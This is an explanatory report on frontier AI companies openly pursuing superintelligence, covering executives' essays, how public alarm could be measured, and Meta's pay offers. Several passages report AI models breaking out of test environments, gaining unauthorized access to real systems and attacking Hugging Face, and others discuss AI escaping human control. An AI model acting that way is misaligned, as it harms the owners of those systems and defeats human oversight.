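# AI companies' open pursuit of superintelligence and public unease

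## What superintelligence means and what is being asked

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. For decades it was a subject for philosophers and science-fiction writers. In 2025 the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier companies, began to say openly that they were building it. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, did so in an essay in June, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's owner, Meta, in a public letter in July. Record pay offers and trillion-dollar building plans accompanied these statements. Meanwhile, campaigners and researchers outside the companies kept warning that such a machine might escape human control, and pollsters found considerable unease about AI.

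The question is whether the companies' own talk alarmed the public more than the safety advocates' warnings did. Even a good poll would have trouble settling this, because the two kinds of talk appeared in the same months and sometimes in the same speech. "Superintelligence" also has no agreed definition, and "alarm" can mean several things. People's views of AI also respond to what AI does, and it did a great deal over this period.

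### The word and its rivals

The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In another passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

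The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularize the modern term. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom left open whether it would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they perform much worse than one brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

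Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a wide readership. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described it as a dense work that had, curiously, become a best-seller, and summed up its argument as the claim that true AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. A blog post, *Superintelligence, WTF* (2025), reports from Google's Ngram viewer, which charts how often words occur in scanned books, that use of the word took off in 2014 after a few earlier appearances. The timing is consistent with Bostrom's book having caused the rise, but doesn't prove it. Many people who knew the word before 2025 had probably met it in connection with a warning, so when companies adopted superintelligence as a goal, some of the alarm that followed may have been a reaction to the word itself.

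Until then, the companies had usually said their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he was preparing a book under the provisional title "Real AI", thought that too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned that a Maryland researcher, Mark Gubrud, had already used the phrase in 1997.

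People have never agreed on what AGI means. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", a definition based on economic value that requires more than matching human performance. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to building a research goal around economic value. They also argue that the term creates an "illusion of consensus" because people use it as though they shared a goal when they do not. Advocates of restrictions have the same problem. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that calls for blocking both AGI and superintelligence, includes a glossary that defines a weak form of AGI as performing at the level of an average person and a partial form as performing at the level of an expert.

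"Superintelligence" has no single agreed definition either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, puts AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that beats large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The paper gives the example of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would have to outdo them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that was much better than any individual scientist but worse than a whole research field would therefore be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not by the DeepMind paper's.

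Companies use the term even more loosely. In *The Endless Rebranding of AI* (July 2025), the technology commentator M.G. Siegler traced a drift from "AGI" to "superintelligence" and attributed it partly to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI and so made that term awkward to use. By then Meta was promising "personal superintelligence" and Microsoft "humanist superintelligence". Siegler concluded that without concrete definitions the whole vocabulary amounts to marketing. That seems about right for the slogans but too sweeping for researchers who define their terms. Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier company Anthropic, has preferred "powerful AI".

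A pollster who asks about superintelligence has to explain the term first, so respondents react to the pollster's explanation, which may be quite different from anything Altman or Zuckerberg had in mind.

### Four kinds of message

The messages that might have alarmed people fall roughly into four groups. Ambition talk presents superintelligence, or the money spent on it, as a goal. Industry warnings come from company leaders who tell the public that their companies' own technology may do great harm. Insider warnings come from employees, often ones who are leaving. Advocates' warnings, such as *Keep the Future Human*, come from campaigners, authors and researchers outside the frontier companies.

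On February 19, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman described both the benefits and the dangers of superintelligence in a 15-minute slot at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to the transcript, dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said OpenAI believed it might be only a couple of years from "early versions of true superintelligence", and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. He said such a system would at some point run a major company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists. He promised cheaper goods and faster growth. But he also warned that centralizing the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", that openly available biology models could help people create new pathogens, and that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency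 for AI. He suggested that people will probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it fairly.

A researcher who sorts messages by speaker would have to put all of Altman's speech in one category. Sorting by passage works better, but most people never heard the passages and saw only what news editors chose. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) led with the call for rules, so anyone who read only the headline received an industry warning. Another outlet could as fairly have led with what he said about 2028.

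Warnings from industry leaders and from insiders are also hard to separate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It reads as an insider warning, but its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose warnings would ordinarily count as coming from the industry.

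Insiders' warnings also reach the public through politicians. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Senator Bernie Sanders took up the warning the next day, noting that the people building the technology admit the danger, and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to an Associated Press story published in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon predicted systems that can "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", a description that is if anything grander than Altman's.

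That overlap feeds a dispute over whether the companies' warnings are really warnings. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction advertises the product's power. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei published his September 2026 essay in favor of slowing down, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a $30 trillion market. O'Sullivan (2025) writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only safeguard against it. Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* and calls the extinction story something the industry itself imposed.

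Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties worry just as much. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The dates support Alexander on where the story came from, since Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI existed. But a warning can work as an advertisement or frighten people whether or not the speaker is sincere, so the speakers' motives can't show how listeners took the words, which is what matters for the question of public alarm.

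### Four meanings of alarm

"Alarmed the public" is just as ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means only that people have heard of the subject. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune, which is extraordinary for a resignation, but that figure doesn't measure how many readers believed him or how many scrolled on.

Most of the polling measures concern, which is what people report when a pollster asks whether AI worries them. Expressing concern takes little effort, and the question itself brings up AI to people who may not have thought about it all year. Salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting, is a more demanding test. Pollsters usually measure it by asking an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, and counting how many people mention AI. A large majority can therefore report concern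 about AI even if almost nobody mentions it unprompted.

The last sense is wanting policy to change, which need not follow from fear. Someone may favor strict rules because of jobs or electricity bills without ever thinking about superintelligence. A badly frightened person may still oppose a pause because China might not pause too. Altman himself asked for regulation in New Delhi, so support for regulation is little evidence that a person is alarmed by him.

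A message can change one of these without changing the others. Quite possibly, company announcements made far more people aware of superintelligence, while the warnings did more to worry the smaller number who read them. Anyone who claims that one side "alarmed people more" has to specify which kind of alarm they mean.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison starts with who came across which message, and how often, because "alarmed more" can mean a larger effect on each person reached or more people alarmed overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies' talk of their ambitions reaches 60 in every 100 people and makes 2% of them newly worried, while advocates' warnings reach 10 in every 100 and make 8% of them newly worried. The warnings are four times as likely to worry each person they reach, but the ambition talk produces 1.2 newly worried people per 100 in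 the population and the warnings only 0.8. An experiment mainly measures the effect per person reached, while the central question is closer to how many people were alarmed overall.

The comparison also needs polls from before and after the messages that ask the same question of the same kind of sample. A single poll taken afterwards is not enough because people choose what they read. Those who pick up a book about the dangers of AI were probably already worried, so finding that its readers are worried proves little. A better measure is the change in opinion among people who encountered the message, minus the change over the same months among people who did not. This works only if opinion in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is sometimes a poor assumption.

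The hardest requirement is to rule out confounders, other events that could have produced the same change. This would have been difficult in September 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Coxon resigned on September 8. The UN's human rights chief called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety the same week, and the following weekend Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing AI development and gave the OpenAI break-in as one of his two reasons. If a pollster had found a jump in concern at the end of that month, any of these events could have caused it. No one can cleanly separate the effect of the break-in from that of the warnings, because the break-in helped prompt at least one warning and some people will have learned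 of it only by reading that warning.

Researchers can separate the effect of a message from that of other events by randomly assigning people to read a company's announcement, an advocate's warning or something unrelated. The groups then differ on average only in what they read, and the events of the month affect all of them alike. But reading a few paragraphs in a survey and answering questions minutes later is a poor substitute for seeing a year of headlines.

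No one has run a study that meets all these conditions for the whole period, so any answer must rely on several kinds of partial evidence. The companies' statements, pay offers and building plans show what people could have reacted to. News coverage, searches, book sales and audience figures give a rough idea of how far each message spread, though seldom of who absorbed it. Tracking polls, which repeat one question over time, show whether and when concern rose, but are weak evidence of why. Polls directly about companies building superintelligence show what people think once someone has described the project to them. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message or messenger, but under artificial conditions. Executives, advocates and critics have also said publicly what they think frightened people. They know the events well, but most of them have a stake in the answer.

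## What company leaders wrote and said

When OpenAI's leaders wrote about superintelligence in 2023, they openly raised the possibility of human extinction. By mid-2025, they and their rivals were writing mostly about abundance, and they sounded much surer that the technology was near.

### From safety problem to product

In May 2023 Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They described superintelligence as AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and get as much done as one of the largest corporations. Citing "the possibility of existential risk", they wanted an international authority to inspect the biggest projects, and they raised the idea of an agreed yearly limit on how fast capabilities could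 grow. They justified building superintelligence by its benefits and by the difficulty of stopping it, which they said would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

Six weeks later Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new research team there in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that OpenAI had no solution for controlling it. In a footnote they said they chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. They promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, and gave themselves four years. Like the earlier post, this one treats superintelligence mainly as a problem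 to solve.

In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) quoted their explanation that the company's name was also its mission and its "entire product road map". Its founding statement describes superintelligence as "within reach". The founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but did not explain how they would know whether safety was ahead.

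Altman gave his first rough timetable in September 2024, in a blog post that said superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days (!)" but might take longer. Morris (2024) calculated in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is almost fourteen, so the phrase could mean any time from 2030 to 2038. Time reported that in December Altman guessed AGI would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", with a long gap between it and superintelligence.

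In January 2025 Sam Altman went further in his post *Reflections*, writing that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to turn its aim "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He granted that this sounded like science fiction and was "somewhat crazy to even talk about". The passage comes near the end of the post, which is mainly about the company's growth and the weekend in 2023 when its board fired him.

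### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman wrote openly about the pursuit of superintelligence in *The Gentle Singularity*, which he posted on his personal blog on June 10, 2025. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to predict. Altman began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. He continued that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

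Altman's evidence for a takeoff was that people were already using AI to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion". He conceded that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help. This is a large concession, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades and nobody called that a takeoff. But Fortune (2025) reported the following week that people had argued hotly about the claim on social media, and that new research suggested Altman might be right. His argument also doesn't require AI to work alone. If AI let researchers do ten years' work in one, progress would speed up enormously even with people in charge of every step.

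Altman then gave dates. He wrote that 2025 had brought agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, that could do "real cognitive work", which was more a report than a forecast. The year 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could work out novel insights, and 2027 "may" bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. His claim about agents has held up, and the break-in of July 2026 showed how much they could do unsupervised. The forecast for 2026 also came true, as by late that year AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The forecast about robots still had a year left. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, noted at the time how much depended on the word "may" and on what counts as a task in the real world, and on a generous reading Altman could hardly be wrong about 2027.

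Altman's essay depends more on its feedback loops than on its dates. Besides the research loop, it describes one in which AI creates economic value that pays for data centers, which then run stronger AI. For a third loop, Altman imagined people making the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, and those robots then digging and refining minerals, driving trucks and running factories to build more robots, as well as the chip plants and data centers that AI needs. As data center production becomes automated, he expected the cost of intelligence to fall toward the cost of electricity. He put an average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. An investor would read this passage as a story about growth, but someone already uneasy about AI would see an industrial economy that doesn't need people at any stage from the mine to the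 data center.

Altman's plan for making superintelligence go well has two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act toward "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He gave social media feeds as an example of failed alignment, because they are very good at keeping people scrolling by exploiting short-term urges that override their long-term preferences. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. He wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides.

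The order of the steps is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening. If the takeoff has started, the first step has a deadline, and Altman did not say when it was or how far the work had progressed. Two years earlier, his colleagues had written that they had no solution and hoped to find one by mid-2027.

Near the end he wrote that OpenAI was many things but "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". In January the company had been beginning to turn its aim toward superintelligence, and by June its chief executive was describing that as its main purpose. His forecasts of when it would arrive varied more. In December 2025, he wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" in ten more years, a much slower timeline than "close" suggests. Two months later, in New Delhi, he spoke of early versions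 in a couple of years. These statements are consistent, because superintelligence could be possible soon and almost certain only later, but few people would have compared them that carefully.

### Zuckerberg's memo and letter

Zuckerberg made his first statement in a memo to his staff on June 30, 2025, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed in full. He announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organization that combined Meta's existing AI research and product teams with a new lab to develop its next generation of models. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight," he wrote, adding that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way".

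Much of the memo is a list of people. Zuckerberg introduced Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, who would run the labs with Wang. He then named eleven researchers, mostly from OpenAI and Google, and the models each had helped build. Meta had been offering such people signing bonuses that Altman put at up to $100 million. In the rest of the memo, Zuckerberg argued that Meta should win because it could afford more computing power than smaller labs, its products reached billions of people, and its structure let it act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness", a reference to his control of the company.

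Zuckerberg didn't mention safety or risk in the memo, and he didn't define superintelligence, so journalists had to supply a meaning. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025) described it as systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans". That description would include a machine that only equaled people, which makes superintelligence hard to distinguish from AGI. Fortune (2025) called it a "vague and theoretical concept" on the day of the announcement.

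Meta published the public version, *Personal Superintelligence*, a month later, on July 30. In it, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He wrote that everyone should have a personal superintelligence to help them reach their goals, create things, have adventures and be a better friend. It would know them deeply and reach them through devices such as glasses that capture what they see and hear. People would spend less time in office software, he predicted, and more time "creating and connecting". This vision fits Meta's business, which includes selling glasses and running social networks.

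In his sharpest passage, Zuckerberg contrasted his vision with that of "others in the industry" who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He gave no names and no evidence. OpenAI's charter lends the charge some support because it sets a goal of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But Altman had made wide access half of his plan seven weeks earlier, so the contrast was less stark than Zuckerberg suggested.

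Zuckerberg ended his letter by saying that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence became a tool for empowering people or "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". Campaigners against superintelligence could have used the same phrase. The letter combines a statement of ambition with a warning about the industry, aimed at other companies. As an advertisement, the passage works only on readers who believe something alarming about the industry.

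Zuckerberg was brief about the dangers of his own product. He said superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, or release for anyone to download and modify. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from its policy of open releases. That reading looks right, because Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that Meta would "resume" releasing some open models, which implies that it had stopped.

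### Microsoft joins in

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team on November 6, 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that AGI is often seen as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond that.

He then wrote a more direct warning than anything in Altman's essay or Zuckerberg's letter. He asked how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He wrote that they would have to do it "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every company and government would have to manage it, along with "the crazy garage tinkerers". He said no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had "a reassuring answer". He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would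 be "a crazy suicide mission".

Suleyman's proposed solution was to build a narrower "humanist" superintelligence that would have limited autonomy, concentrate on particular fields and stay under human control. He gave three applications: a companion for everyone who wants one, cheap clean energy, and medicine. For medicine, he reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as puzzles, while human doctors solved about 20% at best.

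A system that only diagnoses patients, however impressive, is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense or by the definition Suleyman had given a few paragraphs earlier. Chess programs have been better than any person for decades, and nobody calls them superintelligent. Suleyman made superintelligence sound safe largely by applying the word to a narrower kind of system. He also admitted that less careful developers might move faster, in which case Microsoft's restraint would protect people only if others also held back.

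### Why "AGI" gave way to "superintelligence"

Microsoft was late to pursue superintelligence because of its contract with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that the company had earlier agreed not to pursue AGI as part of the partnership, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, describe the same deal as a clear limit on what Suleyman could do when he joined in 2024. If Siegler's account is right, trouble over the contract also affected OpenAI's vocabulary. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, explains that if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose some of its access to future technology. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly pushing to remove the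 clause.

None of this explains Meta, which had no such contract. Its likelier motive was recruitment. Parekh, in *AI: AGI to ASI to Superintelligence*, quotes a Bloomberg article from that summer, which suggested that a bolder goal than AGI, along with a lot of money, helps attract the few researchers who want to work only on the most ambitious problems. That reading fits the list of names in Zuckerberg's memo and the fact that he wrote to his employees first.

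In the same article, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, gave a less cynical explanation. He called the change "a kind of AGI inflation" but also thought it might be a reasonable update, since AGI now seemed closer to many people. That explanation fits Altman, who had announced in January that he knew how to build AGI and could hardly keep presenting it as a distant goal. Brundage added that some people used "superintelligence" for the upper end of what AGI could mean.

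Goldman reported in late August 2025 that the industry was backing away from grand talk altogether. Altman had told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", and OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, had disappointed many people earlier that month. The disappointment may explain why executives grew quieter about AGI at the end of the summer, but not why Altman and Zuckerberg started using the more ambitious term "superintelligence" in June and July, before the model came out.

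Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman that Altman was muddying the definition to avoid regulation. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Vague terms do make laws harder to write, but a company trying to escape regulators' attention would be unwise to start calling itself a superintelligence research company, especially since the new word was already associated with Bostrom's warnings. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies were explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any person, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous".

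Company leaders never entirely dropped the older term, AGI. In his December 2025 post, Altman promised superintelligence but still gave OpenAI's mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

### The summer of 2026

A year after the essay, Altman was describing the singularity as present rather than approaching. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast, in an interview released in the last weekend of July 2026. He expected it to be "hugely positive", and said he was thinking about what came next for the first time in more than a decade.

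Altman's remarks were poorly timed, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the week before. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, also wrote "We are in the Singularity", in reply to a post about recent AI advances that included the attack. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported both men's remarks alongside the attack. Altman had presented the same words about the singularity as good news, but they could easily sound like bad news from Musk, who was replying to a post that mentioned the attack.

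Brian Jackson, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attack did not prove this. The models had escaped their test environment, but they were still pursuing a task that people had set, not goals they had chosen themselves. They could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Whether Altman was right depends largely on what he meant by the singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the term in 2005, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and machines around 2045, with an unmistakable break in history. Altman describes a gradual change during which ordinary life continues. Almost any new AI ability can count as evidence for that kind of singularity, and it is hard to think what would count against it.

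Two weeks later Zuckerberg published a much longer follow-up to his letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 6,542 words and 55 uses of "superintelligence", and found that no competing AI company was named. Zuckerberg still criticized other AI developers, writing that he found it surprising that so much of what they said was "filled with doom". He did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". He wrote that superintelligence's greatest contribution would be "invention, not automation", and predicted that employment would increase over time.

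His case for safety rests on distributing the technology widely. He argued that the courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applied the same reasoning to hacking and business. The argument is weakest when he extends it furthest, to AI that improves itself. He wrote that any lab that refuses to give such a system a substantial share of its computing power will fall behind, so labs must allow some self-improvement while keeping most of their capacity for people's own purposes. He considers letting an AI system direct its own goals "not inherently harmful", provided that the balance of power favors people. He was writing to calm his readers, but some will have learned from him that a leading company thinks it can't abstain from self-improving AI.

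### Reassuring passages and worried readers

Altman, too, had set out to calm people, and the columnist James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter promotes faster technological progress, approved. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he read the essay as a response to Amodei's recent warning that AI might push unemployment to 20% and to Pew Research Center polling in which only 17% of Americans took a positive view of AI, against 56% of experts. He was guessing at Altman's motives, though the guess is plausible. His article also shows that a well-informed observer thought the public was already anxious before Altman or Zuckerberg had said much about superintelligence to a wide audience.

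Pethokoukis saw reassurance throughout the piece, starting with its title. Altman conceded that whole classes of jobs would go away, but immediately added that the world would be getting richer so fast that it could consider policies it never could before. He argued that people had found new things to do after the industrial revolution and would again. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake, he wrote, and people today would think the same of jobs in the far future, though those jobs would feel important to the people doing them. In the 2030s, he predicted, people would still "love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes".

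Pethokoukis was sympathetic to this, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to affect the economy. For the same reason, he doubted the short timeline, and he saw no sign of it in economic data, businesses' adoption of AI or financial markets. He quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who thought Altman and Amodei were at least making "very bold, very testable predictions".

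Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, found the same passages alarming. He thanked Altman for publishing the essay and responded to it almost line by line. He pointed out that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families and swam in lakes, so a promise that the 2030s will be no different in those respects is little more than a promise that people will be alive. He answered the claim that people can adapt to almost anything by saying that nobody adapts to being killed, or to competing with something far more capable. He also argued that earlier machines left people with new work because the machines were tools, but that if AI is better than people at everything, it will do the new jobs as well.

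Mowshowitz was harshest about the two-step plan, which he summarized as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and then muddling through. He also thought the steps conflict. If AI systems act on what everyone collectively wants, it is unclear how much freedom each user has, and someone must decide what the collective wants. Altman's broad bounds might address this, but he left them to a conversation that society had yet to start, and Mowshowitz complained that Altman was avoiding that conversation himself. The essay's last line, a wish that humanity might pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", sounded to him like a request not to regulate.

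I would not expect many people to react as Mowshowitz did, or rather, his reaction depends on having thought about the subject for years.

Altman's plan begins by assuming a solution to the alignment problem, which someone who has never heard of the problem won't notice. Goldman (2025), a reporter who follows the industry closely, made a milder complaint about Zuckerberg's letter, asking in the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* why his pitch on Instagram felt "so underwhelming".

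A reader who commented under Pethokoukis's column had a different concern, that AI developers were "seriously underestimating the boiling rage" around the technology. The reader had heard "more fury than anxiety" in conversation, and argued that people enjoy working, driving and dealing with other people, and that the industry had no realistic plan to replace the income they would lose. One comment can't show what the public thinks, but this reader did not mention machines escaping human control, even after just reading a summary of an essay on superintelligence.

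## Pay offers and trillion-dollar building plans

In the summer of 2025, the pursuit of superintelligence became a story about pay and construction, which a sports or business reporter could cover without explaining the alignment problem. Readers could follow a report that Meta had offered a 24-year-old $250 million without the background needed to follow an argument about superintelligence. The coverage also introduced the word "superintelligence", because Meta had put it in the name of the organization that was hiring.

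The figures in these stories varied widely in quality. Some came from company accounts, others from anonymous sources, and the most famous from a competitor.

### The hiring contest

Meta's largest payment was for Alexandr Wang, although on paper it was buying part of his data company, Scale AI. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that Meta took 49% of Scale and recruited Wang. The price valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its earlier valuation. Meta announced the deal itself, and its 2025 results are consistent with it, listing $18.3 billion spent on stakes in unlisted companies, up from $11 million the year before (Meta, 2026).

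The evidence for $100 million signing bonuses is much weaker. Altman said on the Uncapped podcast in mid-June that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with signing bonuses of that size and even higher yearly pay (Fortune, 2025). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025). Bosworth objected mainly to the suggestion that everyone was getting such an offer. "The market's hot," he said. "It's not that hot." Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, wrote that none of the three had received such a bonus and called the story "fake news".

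Bosworth acknowledged to employees that Meta had offered some recruits $100 million in total compensation, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, which summarizes reporting by Wired. The figure was apparently real for a few people, but Altman had described it wrongly or at least too broadly.

Larger numbers followed, many of them collected in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

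| Payment or offer | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Scale AI, with Wang's move to Meta | $14.3 billion | Confirmed by Meta |
| Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million each, according to Altman | Disputed; Bosworth said some offers reached this in total pay |
| Ruoming Pang, from Apple | $200 million over several years | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Matt Deitke, aged 24 | $250 million over four years | Reported by the New York Times |
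| Unnamed AI executives | Up to $300 million over four years | Reported by Wired; Meta called it false |
| Andrew Tulloch, of the startup Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Reported by the Wall Street Journal; Meta called it "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

Tulloch had not accepted Meta's offer when Axios published its list in August. Even if accurate, such a figure is closer to a maximum than to a salary, because the packages consisted largely of Meta stock. Recruits might have to wait more than four years to receive all the stock and could lose it by leaving early. The packages would also lose value if Meta's share price fell.

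Meta's pay offers were far outside the usual range. Fortune put median pay for the company's research scientists at around $400,000 a year before stock and bonuses, which can double or triple that figure. Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year, roughly 50 to 80 times what a scientist on the median salary would earn with stock and bonuses.

For Meta as a whole, though, pay was the smaller expense. Its spending on stock pay rose by $3.7 billion in 2025, across nearly 79,000 employees, while its capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, rose by $33 billion. The stock figure leaves out cash bonuses and includes raises for employees who had nothing to do with AI, so it is only a rough guide to what the company spent competing for researchers.

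After the departures, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff it felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to Fortune (2025), and he wrote that executives were "recalibrating" compensation. Some insiders spoke of a "summer of comp FOMO", meaning fear of missing out on compensation. The contest was still going in August 2026, when Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz had joined Meta's lab. He had returned to OpenAI only that year after a stint at Thinking Machines.

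### Plans, commitments and money spent

On January 21, 2025, Donald Trump announced Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States, at the White House with Altman and the heads of Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately.

A plan states what a company means to spend, and the company can usually change it with no penalty beyond some embarrassment. A commitment is a signed contract, but how firmly it binds depends on its terms, especially those on cancellation. Spending is money the company has already paid out. News stories have used "investment" for all three, and sometimes for a letter of intent, which two parties sign but which is otherwise little more than a plan.

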